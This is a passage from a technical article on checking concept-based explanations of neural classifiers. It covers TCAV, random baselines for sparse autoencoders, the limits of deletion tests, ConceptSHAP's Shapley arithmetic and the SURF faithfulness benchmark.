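They also used TCAV to learn two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. Each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection, but the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, and the cosine for "rock" was −0.02. An analyst therefore can't treat either "rock" vector as the network's one direction for rocks. The two vectors may still respond to the same things, because many directions can separate the same two sets of pictures when there are hundreds of dimensions.

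Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a collection that resembles the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several. Which recommendation to follow depends on the purpose. Someone explaining a film-review classifier's decisions on film reviews can use a dataset-level concept, even if its direction means something else in news articles. Claiming that the direction represents criticism in general requires checking it on other kinds of text.

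The analyst should also retrieve neighbours from each collection separately. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one collection and hidden the other's pattern.

### How many concepts people can handle

Showing people more concepts can make their judgements less reliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people lists of concepts, varying in length, and asked them to mark which ones were present in photographs. A score calculated from their answers then predicted which of four classes the classifier had chosen.

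| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example pictures per class, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concepts were hardly better than simple example pictures, which took less time. When people could choose from 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how well each number explained the classifier, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest an upper limit of 32. But people already missed more than a quarter of the concepts with a list of eight, so the recognition results don't show a sudden break at 32.

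### Top images that someone has manipulated

Top images can also mislead when someone has altered the network. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained image classifiers to change which images activate their channels most, while keeping the predictions almost the same. (A channel is one of the numbers a layer calculates at every position in the image.) In the classifier AlexNet, they replaced the top images throughout a layer, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

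In another version, they pushed photographs of goldfish into the top ten of many channels. The rest of the ranking changed much less. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.65, which means about 83% of picture pairs kept their order. Someone who looked further down the ranking would have had a better chance of seeing what these channels normally respond to.

Nanfack and colleagues also made the top pictures of biased neurons more balanced between men and women, while the bias in the classifier's predictions stayed almost the same. An inspector who relied on top pictures could therefore approve a biased classifier. The attack requires control over the network's training, so it matters most when a classifier's supplier has a reason to hide something. The attack targeted individual channels, and Nanfack and colleagues did not test whether it would also fool someone who searched the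 altered network for new concept vectors.

An inspector could also generate synthetic images that activate a channel as strongly as possible. The attack on top pictures barely changed these images, so a mismatch between them and the top pictures could be a warning sign. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, changed the synthetic images to arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network responded to ordinary photographs almost exactly as before. An attacker might therefore be able to alter both the top pictures and the synthetic images.

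### Do sparse autoencoders beat random baselines?

With tens of thousands of directions, a sparse autoencoder will probably have some that match recognisable concepts by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which they restricted part of the training:

- With a frozen decoder, the concept vectors keep their random starting values.
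- With a soft-frozen decoder, each concept vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, random values determine which texts activate a direction, apart from a threshold that training can adjust.

They trained all of these on the language model Gemma-2-2B and picked 200 directions from each autoencoder. A second language model described each direction from up to 15 of the texts that activate it most, then used the description to decide which of 100 texts activate the direction. Half of the texts did, at varying strengths, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one design, accuracy was 90% for the ordinary autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen version.

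Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions. However, "soft-frozen" directions are less random than they sound. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction. Two random vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could bring a soft-frozen vector much closer to a real feature than chance would. Training could also change the encoder, which determines which texts activate each direction.

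The frozen encoder, the closest equivalent to the random directions in BERT, did much worse, with only about 30% of its directions scoring above 0.7. This suggests that predicting activations on new texts is a stricter test than looking for a pattern in the top ten, where random directions did as well as neurons. However, the models and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison.

Other results also favour full training. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons of how well a single direction identifies a labelled concept, and the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in 21. They present their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

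One test of image autoencoders used pictures from four points in each direction's activation range. Some trained directions were clearer than random ones, but many in the middle layers remained ambiguous.

Tests with known concepts separate trained and random systems more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a network trained on chess moves. Using autoencoders trained on its activations, researchers could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for an untrained network. Even in this test, a high score could be misleading, since one early layer's score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

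In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match directions to concepts that people have labelled in images. They subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because having more directions makes an accidental match more likely. They also change one attribute of a picture, for example by making a bird's plain belly striped, and check whether the matching directions respond. Of the metrics they evaluated, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

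A trained autoencoder can also be more useful than a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of directions and the same sparsity. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained encoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale where 1 means the right match always ranks first. This shows that training added useful information, but it doesn't show that people would understand the individual directions.

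### Adding controls to the neighbour check

An analyst can guard against these failures by changing how people judge the neighbours.

1. Mix the concept vectors with random directions and with vectors that point at randomly chosen samples. Don't tell the judges which is which.
2. Retrieve neighbours separately from at least two collections, one of which resembles the classifier's training data.
3. Show samples from the whole activation range as well as the top ten, and ask the judges to describe what makes the activation rise.
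4. Give the judges new samples from each collection, and ask them to use their descriptions to predict which ones have higher activations.
5. Compare their accuracy for the concept vectors with their accuracy for the random controls.

For neuron 221, a judge who saw only Quora questions might write "questions about the meaning of songs". That label could predict the top of the Quora ranking well, but it would be useless for Wikipedia, where few sentences ask about songs. Step 3 can expose the same mistake within one collection. If songs are common only in the highest of five activation groups, the direction probably points to a cluster of song questions, but if they become more common from each group to the next, the label has much better support.

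Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an autointerpretability score to images. It tests descriptions on new pictures, but these are either top-ranked or random, so few of them may activate the direction moderately. The test would also need a baseline from random directions. If descriptions of concept vectors predict 80% of comparisons correctly and descriptions of random directions predict 65%, the method has gained 15 percentage points over the baseline, although it beats guessing, at 50%, by 30.

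## Testing whether the classifier relies on the concepts

A concept can pass every check on its neighbours and still have no effect on the classifier's predictions. Bhusal and colleagues show, for example, that CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept for a prediction of "rabbit", while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. People can easily recognise both concepts, so their judgement doesn't show which one the classifier relies on more.

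### Concepts that a network represents but doesn't use

Later layers may not use a direction, as with the asphalt in photographs of police vans. A network can represent a property even when that property doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe to predict the tense of other sentences from the models' activations. For one model design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

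Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. In a related test on the full dataset, Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, and the probe's accuracy for the same model design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Many image classifiers also start from a network trained on another task, so they might inherit concepts they don't need.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a network uses a property, by removing the property from the activations and measuring how performance on the main task changes. As a control, it also removes the same number of random directions, because removing any directions may do some damage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the result as showing that how well a probe can read a property does not correlate with how important the property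 is to the task.

### Adding concepts to an input

Yeh and colleagues tested their film-review concepts by adding five fragments, chosen at random from a concept's 500 nearest neighbours, to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

| Concept | Average prediction after appending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism | 0.103 | −0.413 |
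| 2: negative comments | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3: plot | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4: strong praise | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The predictions moved in the expected directions, which shows that the classifier responds to text like the appended fragments. This is weaker evidence about the concept vectors, because almost any film-review classifier would react to five fragments like "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". A useful control would append fragments that contain equally negative words but lie far from the vector. The small change for the third concept should also be compared with the change from random fragments, since appending as many as 50 disconnected words might shift the prediction by itself.

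Ghorbani and colleagues ran a similar test with images. For each class, they made 100 images by placing segments from the class's four most important ACE concepts at random positions on a blank image. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time (the paper prints 0.001%). Inception-V3 can therefore recognise some classes, such as zebras and basketball, from these segments even when they are randomly arranged.

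However, the segments came from training photographs, so the network had already seen them with the correct label. They may also show more than their concept's name suggests. A segment that a person would call "jersey" can include an arm or part of the court.

### Removing concepts

Adding a concept tests whether it can be enough for a prediction, and removing it tests whether the prediction depends on it. Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 validation photographs. They cut each photograph into segments, assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. With only the top five concepts, accuracy reached about 80% of its original level. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

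These effects are large, but the top five concepts may cover most of the object. If so, removing them from a picture of a police van leaves the network with little more than the street to classify. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried random and reverse orders, but a stricter control would remove equally large areas.

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to deletion tests in general. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept without affecting others. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses two methods, which can give different results. One sets the concept's NMF score to zero and rebuilds the activation from the remaining scores. The other subtracts the activation's projection onto the concept vector:

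a′ = a − (a · c)c,

where c has length 1. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4) and the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the NMF score on the first concept is already 0, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Subtracting the projection onto the first vector gives (0, 4), which also lowers the dot product with the second vector from 5 to 3.2. An analyst who used the second method could therefore blame the first concept for a change that came from damaging the second.

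A concept vector may also encode features other than its concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe gives some weight to other features even under conditions that favour learning only the concept. Removing the probe's direction therefore also partly removes those features.

Kumar and Ahuja's second objection is that deletion produces inputs or activations unlike anything in the training data, on which a classifier can behave erratically. A grey hole in a photograph might confuse the network regardless of what it replaced. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to deal with this. ROAR retrains the model on images with the content deleted, so that holes are no longer unusual, but the test then measures a different model from the one being explained. ROAD fills the holes with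 estimated content instead. The work on ROAD also showed that the shape of a hole can reveal the class, since a grey silhouette of an aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and don't use them. A comparison with random deletions can still rule out some mistakes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) found that removing the ten most influential concepts lowered the predicted class's score much more than removing ten random ones. If the score fell only because deletion produces unusual activations, both removals should lower it about equally, provided they change the activations by similar amounts.

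### Blurring a region and suppressing a direction

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the result can depend on what one removes. The classifier in this 2026 study distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions almost perfectly rebuilds the activations of the classifier's last layer that has a spatial grid. The experiments covered eight hand-picked directions, for features such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and the 50 patches that activated each direction most.

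In one experiment, the researcher blurred the patch, either alone or with its immediate neighbours in the 7 × 7 grid. In the other, he set the direction's score to zero, either at the patch's position or at all 49 positions, then rebuilt the activation and ran the rest of the network. The controls used a random region of the same picture or a random direction.

| Intervention | Drop in correct class's score | Drop in control | Changed predictions | Changed predictions in control |
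|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% | 4.5% |
| Suppress the direction at the patch | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress the direction everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The regions clearly mattered to the classifier, but the individual directions hardly did. One explanation in the paper is that the evidence for a class is spread over several directions and positions. For example, if five directions all respond to landing gear, suppressing one leaves four that still do. Suppressing related directions together would test this explanation.

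The two experiments also remove very different amounts of information. Blurring a patch and its neighbours affects everything visible in up to 9 of the 49 grid positions, or 18% of the picture. Suppressing a direction removes only what that direction represents. The blurred region may include an engine, so the large effect of blurring is not evidence that the classifier relies on the landing-gear direction, or even on landing gear.

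Neither control is ideal. A random region may show sky, while the chosen region always shows part of the aircraft. Because the autoencoder is sparse, a random direction is probably inactive in most pictures, and suppressing it there changes nothing. It would be more informative to compare the chosen region with other parts of the aircraft, and the chosen direction with equally active ones.

### Reviews that people rewrote

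Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to have people change the concept. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed: the food, service, ambiance or noise. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

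The difference between a classifier's outputs for two such versions shows how much the concept affects its prediction for that review. For a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars. People's ratings rose by 1.84 stars for the same kind of change, so the classifier had learned the effect of food quite accurately.

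Abraham and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods could predict these differences. Adapted versions of TCAV and of ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' measure of importance, were hardly better than random at predicting the direction of the effects. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds a real review with the same combination of aspects as the rewritten one and compares the classifier's output for that review with its output for the original.

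The comparison favours the baseline because it uses information about which change people made, which TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't have. Both methods were also used for a task they weren't designed for. ConceptSHAP, for example, normally gives one importance score per concept or class, not an effect for each review. The result still matters to anyone who wants to use such scores to predict what would happen if a concept changed.

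### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score η of a set of concepts among its members. The difficulty is that a concept's contribution depends on which others are already there. Yeh and colleagues borrow a solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages the contribution over every order in which one could add the concepts. For m concepts, the importance of concept cᵢ is

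sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other concepts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The second bracket is the increase in completeness when cᵢ joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before cᵢ.

Two concepts, A and B, can be added in only two orders. Suppose completeness is 0 with neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it comes second. Its importance is the average, 0.55. B adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.35. The table also shows two extreme cases.

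| Case | η with A | η with B | η with both | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some overlap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Duplicates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the XOR case, where TCAV would find no effect, ConceptSHAP gives both concepts equal credit. But a low ConceptSHAP score doesn't always mean that the classifier ignores a concept. Each of the duplicates would score 0.8 without the other, so adding a copy halves the score even though the classifier stays the same.

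The Shapley value is the only way of dividing completeness that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the importance scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that always add the same amount have the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything scores zero.
- Additivity: if a completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under those two.

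Additivity lets Yeh and colleagues calculate a concept's score for each class. They measure completeness on only that class's validation examples, and the average of the concept's class scores, weighted by class size, equals its overall score.

Yeh and colleagues published scores of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141 for the four film-review concepts. These add up to 0.901, but efficiency requires them to add up to the reported completeness of 0.97. They don't explain the gap, which could be estimation error, because they estimated the scores by regression. Regression saves time when there are many concepts, since 53 concepts have about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets, but four concepts have only 16, so an exact calculation would have been possible.

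The gap of 0.069 is larger than the 0.026 difference between the first two concepts. Yeh and colleagues noticed that negative comments scored higher than direct criticism, even though direct criticism had the stronger effect when they appended it. They suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first can't explain. Their explanation is plausible, but the order of the two scores is too uncertain to support it.

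ConceptSHAP also depends on the network g. If g can produce accurate predictions from meaningless concepts, ConceptSHAP will divide the credit among meaningless concepts.

### A linear test of faithfulness

To test faithfulness, Kumar and Ahuja try to calculate the classifier's output from the explanation alone. They argue that this calculation should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning that a person has to do to get from the concepts to the prediction. It should also use the importance scores and reproduce the output for every class. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), therefore multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results:

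ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ.

Here pᵢₖ is the input's score on concept k of class i, αᵢₖ is that concept's importance, and ŷᵢ is the calculated class score. The formula requires no training.

The formula does the same calculation as the last layer of a classifier. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the weights for a class are (3, 4), so the class score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), and we can use 5 as its importance. The activation's dot product with this vector is 2, and multiplying by the importance gives the same score, 5 × 2 = 10. The classifier's own weights are therefore a perfectly faithful explanation with one concept per class.

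SURF measures two errors. The first is the average difference between the true and calculated class scores. For the second, SURF converts both sets of scores into probabilities, adds up the absolute differences between them and halves the sum. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the calculated ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this error is 0.2, because a probability of 0.2 has moved from the first class to the second.

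Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They started with the perfect explanation for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 dataset. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and then its concept vectors as well. A good measure's score should get worse as the explanation becomes more random. The table shows how often the calculated output and the classifier agreed on the most likely class.

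| Measure | Perfect | Random importance | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, g trained with cross-entropy | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Completeness, g trained on class scores | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one on the usual version of completeness. ICE's measure detected the fully random explanation but not random importance scores, because it doesn't use importance scores. With random importance scores, SURF's agreement on the top class fell only slightly, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, so agreement on the top class can hide large errors in the predicted probabilities.

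The check is a serious warning about completeness scores in practice, but it doesn't refute the definition, which assumes the best possible g. The test gave g one class's concept score at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the scores together. Even so, a g that reproduces every class score almost certainly exists for the perfect explanation. Because the layer has 2,048 numbers, a single direction can have a dot product with each of the 101 weight vectors equal to that vector's length. g can then multiply this direction by the concept score to get the right class score every time. Training evidently failed to find such a g, and the very different results for the two training methods also suggest a problem with training.

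### The Caltech-101 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. One of the methods, CDISCO, finds directions with singular value decomposition.

| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
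| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but its explanations still put almost 20% of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The fully random explanation in the earlier check had a probability error of 0.883, about the same as the errors for CRAFT and for Yeh and colleagues' method, though the random explanation used only one concept per class.

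The autoencoder also had the smallest errors on two other image classifiers, although its probability error on one of them, VGG11, was 0.567. MCD did better on a network that predicts face attributes, matching 96.6% of attributes compared with the autoencoder's 81.9%.

Some of these errors come from how Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt the methods. ICE, CRAFT and MCD look for concepts within one class, but SURF also applies the concepts for "rabbit" to photographs of other classes. Yeh and colleagues' method learns concepts for all classes together, so Kumar and Ahuja trained 100 vectors and kept the five most important for each class. This discards most of the vectors for each class, even though they were trained jointly. The autoencoder, by contrast, could choose five directions for each activation from a shared set of 505.

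Some importance scores are also unsuitable for the formula because they aren't weights for calculating class scores. ICE uses TCAV scores, which are shares of images, and ConceptSHAP scores are shares of accuracy. In the example above, replacing the importance of 5 with a TCAV score of 0.9 would reduce the class score from 10 to 1.8, even though the concept vector is perfect. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importance directly from the classifier's weights, which suits the formula much better.

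The benchmark therefore shows that people can't add up the numbers in most of these explanations to get the classifier's output. It is weaker evidence of whether the concept vectors themselves are good. SURF also covers only the last layer, because the path from an earlier layer to the output isn't linear. Many of the concepts in this literature, including ACE's, come from earlier layers.

### Few concepts or faithful ones

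An explanation with more concepts can account for more of the classifier's output, but Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that people find long lists harder to use. Extra concepts also don't always make an explanation more faithful. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CDISCO, CRAFT, ICE and the method of Yeh and colleagues improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they levelled off, which suggests stopping where further concepts add little. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only with few concepts, although an earlier deletion test had suggested it was more faithful in general.

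MCD can also reproduce the class scores exactly if it includes the leftover subspace, but Kumar and Ahuja set that part to zero because nobody can interpret it. Their perfect explanation, which needs only one concept per class, also reproduces the scores but is hard to interpret. Its vector for "rabbit" is whatever combination of ears, fur and grass raises the rabbit score, so it doesn't show which features the classifier relies on. They therefore recommend using SURF alongside a test of whether people understand the concepts.

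Another option is to change the classifier instead of the explanation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that lets users trace each concept's contribution to the class score from any layer. The concepts are shared between classes, and people found them easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. The classifier remained competitive on ImageNet, but this approach requires building a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.
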